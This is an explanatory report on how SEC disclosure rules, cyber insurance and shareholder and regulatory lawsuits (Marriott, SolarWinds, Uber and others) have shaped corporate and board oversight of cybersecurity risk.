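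That effect is modest and uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Most victims never complain to the FTC, and a letter about a breach may prompt some of them to, which would hide part of the benefit. The study also can't show why identity theft fell. People who got letters may have watched their bank accounts more closely, which would have nothing to do with boards, or companies may have improved their security to avoid sending the letters.

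There is better evidence that companies hide serious attacks when they can. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Companies lost about 0.7 percent of their market value after an attack they had disclosed and 3.6 percent after one they had withheld. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the worse attacks. Some of the gap may be a penalty for the concealment itself, but either way, voluntary disclosure gives investors too favorable a picture.

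The 2023 rules have led companies to report more incidents, but the reports are not very informative. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies from roughly the first year. It found that reported incidents had risen by 60 percent since the rules took effect, and that companies made 78 percent of the disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident. But fewer than one in ten disclosures described the incident's material impact, the information investors most need.

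Some companies reported incidents they did not consider material. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both used Item 1.05 to report break-ins by Russian government hackers, while saying the attacks had not materially affected their business. So many others did the same that in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could recognize the serious ones.

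Early reports can also badly understate an attack. In February 2024 the health-care company UnitedHealth reported an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American medical system. UnitedHealth said it had not determined that the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack eventually cost the company about $3 billion. UnitedHealth may well have been honest about what it knew that week, and the rule's short deadline makes such mistakes likely.

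None of this directly measures what directors do. The big rise in boards' attention in the CyLab surveys came before 2016, so the 2018 guidance and the 2023 rules can't have caused it. They probably made that attention more regular and spread it to more boards. The state notification laws are more likely to have started the change, since they helped make the large breaches public.

### Boilerplate and help for hackers

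Critics complain that much of this disclosure is boilerplate, standard wording that would fit any company. Lawyers have good reason to write that way, since a vague sentence is hard to prove false. A typical annual report says that the audit committee is responsible for cyber risk and receives regular updates, which tells investors very little.

Even a dull disclosure can be held against the company. If the annual report says that a committee hears from the security chief every quarter, shareholders can later ask for the minutes. Regulators can also penalize a company for describing a known attack as a mere possibility. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay the SEC $4 million for doing this after hackers had broken into its systems. The case was one of several that grew out of the attack on SolarWinds.

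A more serious worry is that the reports help attackers. Companies told the SEC that announcing an attack before they had contained it would tip off the intruders and draw other hackers to the same weakness. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, supported the annual disclosures but objected to early incident reports for this reason, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*. Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the rules and titled her dissent "Harming Investors and Helping Hackers".

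Critics of the rule got an example in November 2023, when a gang that had stolen data from MeridianLink, a company that makes software for lenders, complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to report the theft within four days. The deadline was not yet in force, but criminals had clearly seen that they could use a disclosure rule to pressure a victim.

The SEC had changed its proposal to meet some of these objections. Companies don't have to say whether they have fixed the problem, or give technical details that would get in the way of fixing it. They can also delay a report if the US attorney general determines that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T got two such delays before it announced the theft of its call records. This exception doesn't help an ordinary company that needs another week to get the intruders out, so the objection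 still has some force. But customers and suppliers may need that week to protect themselves, and a company under attack isn't neutral about how long they should wait.

### Could the SEC repeal its rules?

In May 2025, five banking groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argued among other things that public reports conflict with confidential reporting to the government. In January 2026, the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on reforming Regulation S-K, the set of disclosure rules that includes Item 106. In April 2026, the banking groups asked the SEC to repeal both items or narrow them sharply. According to the securities-law blog Free Writings, they argued that Item 106 gives cyber risk too much weight, because no other risk has its own disclosure requirement of this kind. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026),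 they also asked for matching changes to the rules for foreign companies.

They have some sympathy inside the SEC. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has named cybersecurity disclosure as an area to streamline, according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. But Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reported that many lawyers in January 2026 still expected the agency to watch companies' cyber disclosures closely, because Atkins stresses the disclosure of material information.

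Both items were still in force in early December 2026. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, covers executives' pay and would not change Item 106. A wider proposal on Regulation S-K might change it, since Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists cybersecurity among that proposal's possible subjects.

If the SEC repealed both items, companies would no longer face the four-day deadline or have to describe the board's oversight of cyber risk every year. They would still have to avoid misleading investors and, under an older rule, describe the board's role in overseeing risk. State laws would still require them to notify customers whose data they had lost, and New York's financial regulator would still expect directors to read the security reports.

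## Did cyber insurers make companies more secure?

The state notification laws gave insurers a new product to sell. Once companies had to tell customers about stolen data, the customers could sue, and companies wanted insurance to cover the legal fees and settlements. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that these class actions were often the largest direct cost of a breach. They cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying the victims.

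Insurers had covered some computer losses since the late 1970s, though few customers made claims. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude these losses from general business policies, which pushed companies toward separate cyber policies. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) describes California's notification law, which brought in a large group of serious buyers from the credit card industry, as one of the events that then expanded the market.

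### The hope for private regulators

By 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would make computers more secure, as they had made buildings safer from fire. Fire insurers had worked out which precautions prevented losses and made their customers adopt them, and building codes later required many of the same precautions. On October 22 of that year, the Department of Homeland Security brought 60 people from insurance, industry, universities and government to Arlington, Virginia, to discuss why the market for cyber insurance was still small.

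Insurers seemed better placed than the government to regulate security. They could learn from past claims which defenses worked and charge lower premiums to companies that used them. They also rewrote their policies every year, while a regulation could take many years to pass. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a 2006 paper, had already made a similar argument. Some of the early policies it examined didn't cover companies that failed to back up their files.

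At the workshop, Jason Averill, a fire safety engineer at the government's standards agency, gave good reasons to doubt the comparison. He explained that fire is mostly a matter of physics, so last year's fires are a good guide to next year's. Arson makes up only about 7 percent of fires, and most arsonists are unsophisticated juveniles. Hackers are usually skilled, and they change their methods when their targets improve their defenses.

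Thomas Finan, who led the department's work on insurance, later told Congress that the department had hoped insurers would find the cybersecurity equivalent of sprinklers. *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management* (Finan, 2016) concluded that insurers might do so one day, but that "they are not there yet".

### How insurance was supposed to improve security

A company usually renews its cyber policy every year. It first fills in a questionnaire about its security, including whether it encrypts its data, how quickly it fixes known software flaws and whether it has a plan for responding to an attack. The insurer should be able to judge from the answers how likely the company is to make a claim.

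The insurer can then refuse to cover the company until it adopts a particular security measure, or control. This is the most direct kind of pressure, but it works only if the company can't easily get cover from another insurer that requires less.

Insurance normally makes people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by charging careful customers less and by making every customer pay the first part of any loss.

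Finally, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the company lied about its security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation.

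Such cases are alarming for other customers, but it's hard to tell how common they are. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment (*Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, 2025). Most of the unpaid claims probably weren't refusals. More than a third were on excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit, and companies often report an incident before they know whether it will cost enough for the insurer to owe them anything.

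### Where it broke down

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance helped companies cover the costs of attacks but did little to prevent them. One reason was that insurers never got good data. The notification laws produced plenty of information about stolen personal data, and cover for that kind of breach was easy to buy by 2012. But companies had no duty to report most other attacks, and insurers had no claims data on losses they had never covered. Even when a client made a claim, the insurer might avoid collecting a detailed account of what went wrong, because people suing the client could obtain it and use it in court.

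The Department of Homeland Security tried to help by hosting a working group of insurers and security chiefs, who met from 2014 to design a shared, anonymous store of data on cyber incidents. By September 2015 they had agreed on 16 kinds of information that companies should contribute, including the cost of each incident and which controls had failed. But the department had no plans to build the store itself. Congress didn't order companies to report serious incidents until 2022, when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

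Better records would have been of limited help, because attackers adapt. If every insured company adopts a defense that stopped most of last year's attacks, criminals have a reason to find a way around it. An insurer might correctly identify the most effective precaution in 2018 and still misjudge losses in 2020.

A more basic weakness of the questionnaires was that insurers rarely checked the answers. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Finding those accounts takes time and expertise, and an insurer that spends heavily on inspections can lose business to one that doesn't. Underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, told Finan that they usually asked just 20 to 25 basic questions, enough to turn away only the worst-prepared companies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat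 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security controls.

Since insurers couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. This is Schwarcz and Wolff's most damaging point, because it means a company couldn't lower its premium by improving its security. They published in 2025, but a corporate risk manager had already complained at the 2012 workshop that many insurers decided whether to cover a company by looking only at its revenue.

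### Ransomware and the demand for multi-factor authentication

Insurers became much more demanding after ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020. For the 20 largest groups of US cyber insurers, the average loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes to pay claims) rose from 44.6 percent in 2019 to 66.9 percent in 2020, according to Insurance Journal (2021). At least one group paid more in claims than it collected in premiums.

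Insurers had not seen this coming. The average price of a policy rose by less than 1 percent in 2020, as Ayers (2021) notes, but industry reports described increases of 15 to 50 percent from the last quarter of that year. In 2021 the premiums collected by US-based insurers rose by 75 percent while the number of policies fell by almost 7 percent. The NAIC's totals imply that the average premium per policy went from about $690 in 2020 to $1,290 in 2021 and $1,860 in 2022. (These averages are low because they include millions of small add-ons to other policies.)

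Many companies also got less coverage for their money. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that insurers had lowered coverage limits for customers in riskier fields such as health care and education.

At the same time, many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, especially for staff logging in remotely. This is the strongest case of cyber insurers changing what companies did. The demand was simple, and it addressed the weakness that let criminals into Colonial Pipeline's network in 2021. Companies also had fewer alternatives, because many insurers were raising prices and turning customers away.

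It is less clear how much of the change insurers caused. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits them with making multi-factor authentication standard but gives no data. New York's financial regulator had required it for many remote logins since March 2018, and President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt it in May 2021. The attacks must also have persuaded some companies. Insurers probably sped up the change most at mid-sized companies that no regulator was watching closely.

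#### Did losses fall?

There is no good measurement of how much the insurers' demands reduced losses. Loss ratios fell after 2020, but a loss ratio can fall because claims fall or because premiums rise. The 2021 drop came mostly from higher premiums. *Best's Market Segment Report* (2022), from the insurer-rating agency AM Best, found that the number of claims rose by 16 percent that year and the loss ratio fell only modestly. Because premium income grew so much, insurers must have paid considerably more for attacks in 2021 than in 2020.

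Later figures are more encouraging, but they have several possible explanations. The insurance broker Aon reported that the average ransom its US clients paid fell by 77 percent in 2024, and the NAIC attributes this to better controls and better negotiation. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying, and insurers had been asking about backups for years. But police also disrupted some of the largest ransomware gangs in 2024. Aon's clients may also be better prepared than most, because Aon sells advice on cyber risk.

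The number of cyber insurance claims has kept rising. US-based insurers received 56,323 in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2017 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Many more companies now have cyber insurance, so this doesn't show that security got worse. For companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the insurer Chubb recorded fewer claims per policy than the year before, but the average cost per claim doubled to $4.4 million.

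### When prices fell again

High prices made cyber insurance profitable, which attracted competition. In 2024 US premiums shrank for the first time, and by 2025 prices worldwide had fallen 22 percent from their mid-2022 peak. US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, even though the loss ratio had risen to 53 percent in 2025. An analyst at AM Best told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, but that this time prices were falling faster while losses rose. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in September that prices were still going down but might be close to their floor.

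Insurers have the most power over customers when cover is scarce. In 2021, a company that didn't want to install a security control risked having no insurance, but in 2026 it can look for a less demanding insurer. Companies still have good reason to keep the controls they already installed, such as multi-factor authentication, but insurers are less able to make them adopt new ones.

Insurers may press companies to improve their security again after the next bad year. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which insurers charge too little for another year or two, then have to raise prices sharply, offer less cover and tighten their standards, much as they did in 2021. In that case, insurers would ask for better security only after a wave of attacks had cost them money.

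### Silent cover and NotPetya

For years, many insurers covered cyberattacks without meaning to. A factory's fire insurance might pay for a fire that a hacker had started, because the policy didn't mention hackers. This is called silent cover, which means insurance that may pay for a new kind of loss because the policy neither names nor excludes it. Insurers who don't know they are covering a risk don't charge for it or ask customers how they manage it. Many companies also believed their ordinary policies covered cyberattacks and saw no need for separate cyber insurance.

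Insurers at the 2012 workshop had foreseen the problem. One predicted that large insurers would start to exclude cyber losses from general policies. Another warned that insurers would struggle to apply their standard war exclusion to a cyber claim unless the attack was clearly an act of war or the policy specifically mentioned cyber war.

Five years later the drugmaker Merck made such a claim. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine and made files permanently unreadable. Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion. NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion in total, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

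Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered all risks it didn't exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that a Russian military attack fell under the exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022. The judge found that companies would reasonably take the exclusion to mean traditional warfare, and that insurers had known about cyberattacks by governments for years but hadn't changed the wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

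Insurers had started to change their policy wording before the courts ruled. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers cover large and unusual risks, told its members that every policy must state clearly whether it covers cyber losses. The requirement applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other kinds in later stages. From March 2023 Lloyd's also required separate cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from government-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

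These rules ended most silent cover at Lloyd's but not everywhere. International insurance supervisors still called silent cover a critical concern in a June 2026 report, according to Insurance Portal's *Non affirmative coverage a growing regulatory concern*.

Clearer policy wording probably helped security a little. Once a company's property insurer excluded cyberattacks, the company had to either buy a cyber policy, which meant answering questions about its security, or knowingly go without cover. But the new exclusions also left the worst attacks largely uninsured, and insurers have little reason to make customers prepare for an attack that cripples a country if they will never have to pay for it.

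### Profitable insurance without better security

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, takes a more favorable view of cyber insurers. He argues they have priced their total losses fairly well, even for large attacks. He says insurers usually aim for a loss ratio of 40 to 60 percent. A ratio above 90 percent suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40 percent suggests they charged too much.

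| Year | Loss ratio, US cyber insurance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | Trout |
| 2019 | 44.6% (20 largest groups) | Insurance Journal |
| 2020 | 66.9% (20 largest groups) | Insurance Journal |
| 2024 | 48.7% | Hinton |
| 2025 | 53% | Hinton |

The 2017 loss ratio is Trout's best-known test, because it was still low even though NotPetya happened that year. Among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only the worst-hit 5 percent or so had loss ratios above 100 percent between 2015 and 2017, and they typically recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but premiums did not rise much afterward.

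NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Merck alone claimed almost half of the $3 billion on its property insurance. Much of the damage therefore never appeared in the loss ratio for cyber policies. The low ratio shows that cyber insurers did well in 2017, but not that insurers had charged enough to cover an attack like NotPetya.

Trout attributes the 2020 losses to insurers' failure to foresee the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff see the losses as proof that insurers didn't understand ransomware. Both could be right. Insurers survived their mistake by charging more the following year, and the 20 largest groups together had still paid out less in claims than they collected in premiums.

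Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less than it seems, because pricing a whole market well is much easier than pricing each customer well. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers of the same size in the same industry and charges each $50,000 a year, or $5 million in total. If it expects ten claims averaging $250,000, it expects to pay out $2.5 million, a healthy loss ratio of 50 percent. It doesn't need to know which customers will make the claims.

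Suppose the careful half of the customers make only two of those claims and the careless half make eight. If the insurer could tell them apart and kept the same loss ratio for each group, it would charge each careful company $20,000 and each careless one $80,000. A careless company could then save $60,000 a year by improving its security. When everyone pays $50,000, better security doesn't lower its premium, though it may still want to avoid an attack for other reasons, such as keeping its customers.

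Trout accepts that a good overall result is little evidence that insurers price individual customers correctly. He also notes that cyber insurers have stayed profitable partly by excluding or capping the largest losses.

In theory, an insurer that could identify careful companies could win them from rivals with lower prices. Some newer insurers try to measure security directly. At-Bay, for example, scans its customers' systems over the internet and warns them about weaknesses. Its loss ratio in 2025 was 73 percent, well above the market's 53 percent. One year's results for one insurer prove little, since At-Bay may have had different kinds of customers or worse luck, but they don't suggest that anyone has yet found a measure that reduces cyber losses the way sprinklers reduce fire losses.

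### Did insurance put cyber risk before the board?

Nobody seems to have counted how often a board first discussed cyber risk because the company's insurance was up for renewal. This was probably rare in 2012. A risk manager at the workshop said that boards now talked about cybersecurity but still weren't asking whether their companies were insured against cyber risk. An insurer there estimated that only about a quarter of companies had a cyber policy.

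Another insurer thought that company leaders engaged the whole workforce on cybersecurity only when the company was being assessed for insurance or had already lost money to an attack. Applying for a large policy can take a lot of work. One operator of critical infrastructure had its top technical staff explain its defenses to about 30 insurers, 15 of which agreed to share the cover. But these staff worked for the managers, and the company could have completed the process without a director asking a question.

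The timing also makes insurance an unlikely cause of the first big change in boards' behavior. In the CyLab surveys, the share of boards that actively governed computer security nearly doubled between 2012 and 2015, when many insurers were asking only a couple of dozen basic questions. Finan told Congress in 2016 that many companies still treated cyber risk as a problem for the IT department. Some underwriters wanted to know whether a company's leaders took security seriously, but others could set a price without finding out.

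Renewals were harder to ignore in 2021. A finance chief whose premium had doubled, or whose insurer was threatening to withdraw cover, had good reason to tell the board. Directors would then hear that the company had to pay for multi-factor authentication before its policy ran out. Most large companies' boards had already been hearing about cyber risk for years, so insurance more likely gave them a deadline for that one security measure than introduced them to the subject.

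## Did lawsuits hold directors to account for breaches?

Four kinds of legal case can follow a large breach, and only one of them is aimed mainly at directors.

People whose data hackers stole can bring a class action against the company, in which a few of them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The company pays any settlement with help from its cyber insurers.

Investors can bring a securities suit, arguing that the company misled them about its security and that they paid too much for their shares as a result. They often sue senior executives too, but the company and its directors' and officers' insurers normally pay. Current shareholders own the company, so they bear part of the cost of compensating the investors who overpaid.

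Derivative suits are the kind of lawsuit aimed at directors. Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for settling one, since the company would be paying itself. Insurers can pay instead, and usually do.

Regulators and prosecutors bring the remaining cases. The company pays most of the fines, but individuals can also lose their own money or, in theory, go to prison.

### The early derivative suits

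Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham three times between 2008 and 2010 and took the card details of more than 600,000 customers. A shareholder asked the board to sue the people responsible, and sued when the board refused. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in October 2014. Judges rarely overrule a board that has looked into a demand and turned it down in good faith, and Wyndham's directors could show they had discussed the attacks at 14 board meetings.

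The claims against Target's directors failed for a different reason. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed them in July 2016, after a special committee decided that the company should not pursue them. Minnesota courts accept such a decision if the committee was independent and investigated in good faith, so the judge did not have to decide whether the directors had done their job.

Home Depot shareholders sued the company's directors, arguing that they knew its security was weak and took too long to fix it. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed the suit in November 2016, because the audit committee had received regular reports and the company had a plan to improve. The shareholders appealed, and Home Depot settled by paying their lawyers $1.125 million, according to The D&O Diary. Neither the company nor its shareholders received any money, but Home Depot agreed to change how it managed security,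 including by rehearsing its response to an attack and telling the board what share of the technology budget went to security.

Yahoo was the first big exception. In January 2019 its former directors and officers settled a derivative suit for $29 million. The facts were unusually bad for them, because the company had kept quiet about the theft for so long and shareholders could point to a definite loss, the cut in the price Verizon paid for the company. The settlement recovered only about 8 percent of that loss.

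A derivative suit against Equifax's directors and officers over its breach settled for $32.5 million in 2020, although The D&O Diary suggested in June 2021 that Yahoo's might be the only such suit to have made any progress.

### Marriott

In September 2016 the hotel group Marriott bought its rival Starwood for about $13 billion. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since July 2014. Marriott found them in September 2018 and announced in November that they had exposed the personal data of up to 500 million guests, including some passport numbers.

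The shareholders' case seemed promising. Marriott's board had ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk in 2016, yet it never ordered a check of Starwood's security before completing the purchase. Five days after the companies signed the deal, Starwood disclosed that malware had infected payment systems at 54 of its hotels. Nobody told Marriott's board about this before the deal closed.

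The Delaware judge Will (2021) dismissed the suit in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*. The claim about the purchase failed because the shareholders filed about ten weeks after the three-year deadline, having spent much of the previous year getting records from Marriott. Will therefore never decided whether the directors had breached their duty by buying Starwood without checking its security.

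The remaining claim, under *Caremark*, concerned the two years after Marriott bought Starwood. Marriott's directors had a system for hearing about cyber risk. Managers and auditors regularly briefed the board or its audit committee, and outside consultants assessed Starwood's security.

The shareholders relied mostly on ignored warnings. In February 2017 managers told the board that Starwood had not required its hotels to meet the card industry's security standard. It also hadn't required them to encrypt card data from end to end, or to replace card numbers with meaningless substitutes. Will gave two reasons why this was not enough:

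1. The warnings were not about breaking the law. Card companies and banks impose the industry standard by contract, and the shareholders had no evidence that the directors knew of any law that Marriott was violating.
2. The directors had not ignored the warnings. At the same meeting, managers told them that work to fix the problems would start immediately. The full board heard nothing more about it for a year, and Will thought the plan was probably too slow. But a flawed effort is not the same as a deliberate failure to act.

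The shareholders also complained that Marriott had waited too long to tell its guests. The board learned about the malicious software on September 18, 2018, but investigators found out only on November 19 that the hackers had reached personal data. Marriott announced the breach 11 days later, and Will did not consider that timing a sign of bad faith.

Will also stressed that "Marriott was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator." This is an important difference from Blue Bell, whose own plants made the contaminated ice cream. But Britain's data protection regulator did fine Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020 for failing to protect guests' data. Will noted the fine in a footnote but said the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly allowed the violation. The shareholders would have had a much better case if a manager had told the board in 2017 that Starwood's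 systems broke a particular law, and the directors had decided to do nothing.

Marriott had already won the securities suit, which federal judge Paul Grimm dismissed in June 2021, partly because of how the company had worded its statements. According to The D&O Diary, Marriott had said only that protecting data was critical, which could be true even if its security was weak. Investors suing Equifax could point to specific claims that the company's security was good.

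### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software helps other organizations manage their computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needs access to customers' systems. Russian government hackers got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion, possibly as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Up to 18,000 customers then installed the code when they updated Orion. The hackers used it to break into far fewer networks, including those of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

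The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020, after finding the hackers in its own network. SolarWinds's shares lost almost 40 percent of their value, far more than is usual after a breach.

#### The suit against the directors

Two pension funds and two other shareholders sued SolarWinds' directors in November 2021. The board's record was much worse than Marriott's. SolarWinds had listed its shares in October 2018, and according to the shareholders, the full board did not discuss cybersecurity once in the next 26 months. It had assigned the subject to two committees. One of them, the governance committee, heard one briefing, in February 2019, and planned another discussion that it never held. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" since 2017 and was still using it when an outsider warned the technology staff in November 2019.

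In Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the judge, Sam Glasscock, agreed that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for companies that provide online services. This was the phrase that had counted against Blue Bell's directors. Glasscock dismissed the suit anyway, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. No law told SolarWinds how to protect itself from hackers. The SEC's 2018 guidance was about what to tell investors, and the New York Stock Exchange's guide to cybersecurity was not binding. How much effort to put into stopping criminals was therefore a business risk.
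2. No Delaware court had ever held directors liable just for failing to monitor a business risk. Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which one might. He also doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to what the board did, but he didn't need to settle either question.
3. Even if the duty covered cybersecurity, the shareholders had to show bad faith. The directors had given the job to two real committees, one of which had held a briefing and then added cybersecurity to its charter. Glasscock called the committees' reporting to the board "subpar", but poor reporting is different from making no attempt to set up a system.
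4. The directors had not knowingly ignored any warnings. Nobody had told them about the password, and the 2019 briefing described attacks that the company had successfully handled.

The last step is uncomfortable because it means directors are safer if managers tell them less. The duty to set up a reporting system is supposed to prevent this, but it evidently doesn't require much. SolarWinds's directors met it with two committees that never reported to the full board on cyber risk.

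Different facts could have changed the result. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Decision on Caremark Liability for Cybersecurity Failure*, the law firm pointed out that some industries have binding security rules. For companies in those industries, cybersecurity may be a legal obligation as well as a business risk. New York's Part 500 is one example. If a bank's directors knew what it required and did nothing, they would look much more like Blue Bell's directors than SolarWinds's. The SEC's 2023 rules would probably help shareholders less, because they require companies to describe their security but don't set a standard for it.

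The shareholders would also have had a stronger case if the committees had existed only on paper, or if a committee had heard about a specific threat and kept it from the board. As it was, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023, according to H2O's online casebook entry, *Constr. Indus. Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*.

#### The cases about what SolarWinds said

SolarWinds investors did better by suing over the company's public statements. The company had posted a security statement on its website describing strict rules for passwords and system access. A federal judge in Texas allowed the securities suit to go ahead. SolarWinds settled for $26 million, according to the investors' law firm, BLB&G, on its page *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds Corporation*.

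In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, but not its directors. It was the first time the agency had sued a company's security chief over cybersecurity disclosures. The SEC argued that the security statement on SolarWinds' website was false, citing employees' messages and presentations about weak security. It also made the more ambitious claim that passwords and other defenses against hackers counted as "internal accounting controls", which listed companies must by law keep adequate.

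In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He ruled that the law on accounting controls covers financial accounting, so the SEC could not use it to punish poor cybersecurity (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). He also rejected the claims about how the company announced the attack, but let the fraud claim about the statement on its website proceed.

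A year later, under new leadership, the SEC told the court that it had agreed on a settlement in principle. But on November 20, 2025, it dropped the whole case permanently. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and might take a different view of other cases, so the decision gives other security chiefs little guidance. Brown had spent two years as a defendant in a fraud case. Investors were the only people to receive money over the attack from these three cases.

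### The people below the board

#### Uber

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's security chief in 2015, received the harshest punishment over a breach. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) describes his case as the first in which the US government criminally charged a corporate official for mishandling a hack.

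When Sullivan joined Uber, the FTC was investigating the company over a 2014 breach. He testified to the agency about how Uber protected its data. In October 2016, hackers broke in again by much the same method and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people, and nobody at Uber told the FTC.

Instead, Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement but did not tell the company's general counsel. In 2017 Sullivan misled Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, by claiming that the hackers had downloaded no data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, Uber fired Sullivan and announced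 the breach.

In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the agreement had made the hackers' access legitimate. In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) rejected this argument because a company can't authorize a hack after it has happened. In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) opposed the request.

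Sullivan was convicted for covering up Uber's breach. Prosecutors didn't need to show that Uber's security was bad, and they couldn't have convicted him for that anyway. Their case was strong because the FTC was already investigating Uber, which had a legal duty to tell it about the breach. A similar cover-up would be harder to prosecute at a company that no regulator was investigating.

Regulators have also taken milder action against executives. In January 2023 the FTC finalized an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over a breach that exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The order gives Rellas a duty that insurance can't take over. For ten years, he must make sure that any company he runs, including after he leaves Drizly, has a proper security program if it collects data on more than 25,000 people.

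#### McDonald's

The *Caremark* cases had all concerned directors until January 2023, when the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on a suit against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment at the company and of harassing employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors had a duty of oversight.

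Judge Travis Laster disagreed. Officers run the company day to day and are usually the first to see a problem, so they must make a good-faith effort to gather information and report serious warnings upward. For most officers, this duty covers only their own part of the business. The head of human resources doesn't have to watch the company's accounts, for example, though a warning may be so serious that any officer should report it. Shareholders who sue an officer must still prove bad faith.

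The ruling was not about cybersecurity, but its reasoning could apply to a security chief who learns of a serious weakness and deliberately keeps it from the board. It may not cover every security chief, since many rank too low to count as officers under Delaware law.

Officers have another protection in practice, because shareholders will usually need a good case against the directors before they can bring any case against an officer. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem. That left a board that could decide impartially whether to sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders couldn't sue in its place, and Laster dismissed the claim against him too.

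### Who paid, and how much

The settlements over the best-known breaches show how little of the money came from suits against directors:

| Company | Victims' class action | Securities suit | Derivative suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | $380.5 million | $149 million | $32.5 million |
| Yahoo | $117.5 million | $80 million | $29 million |
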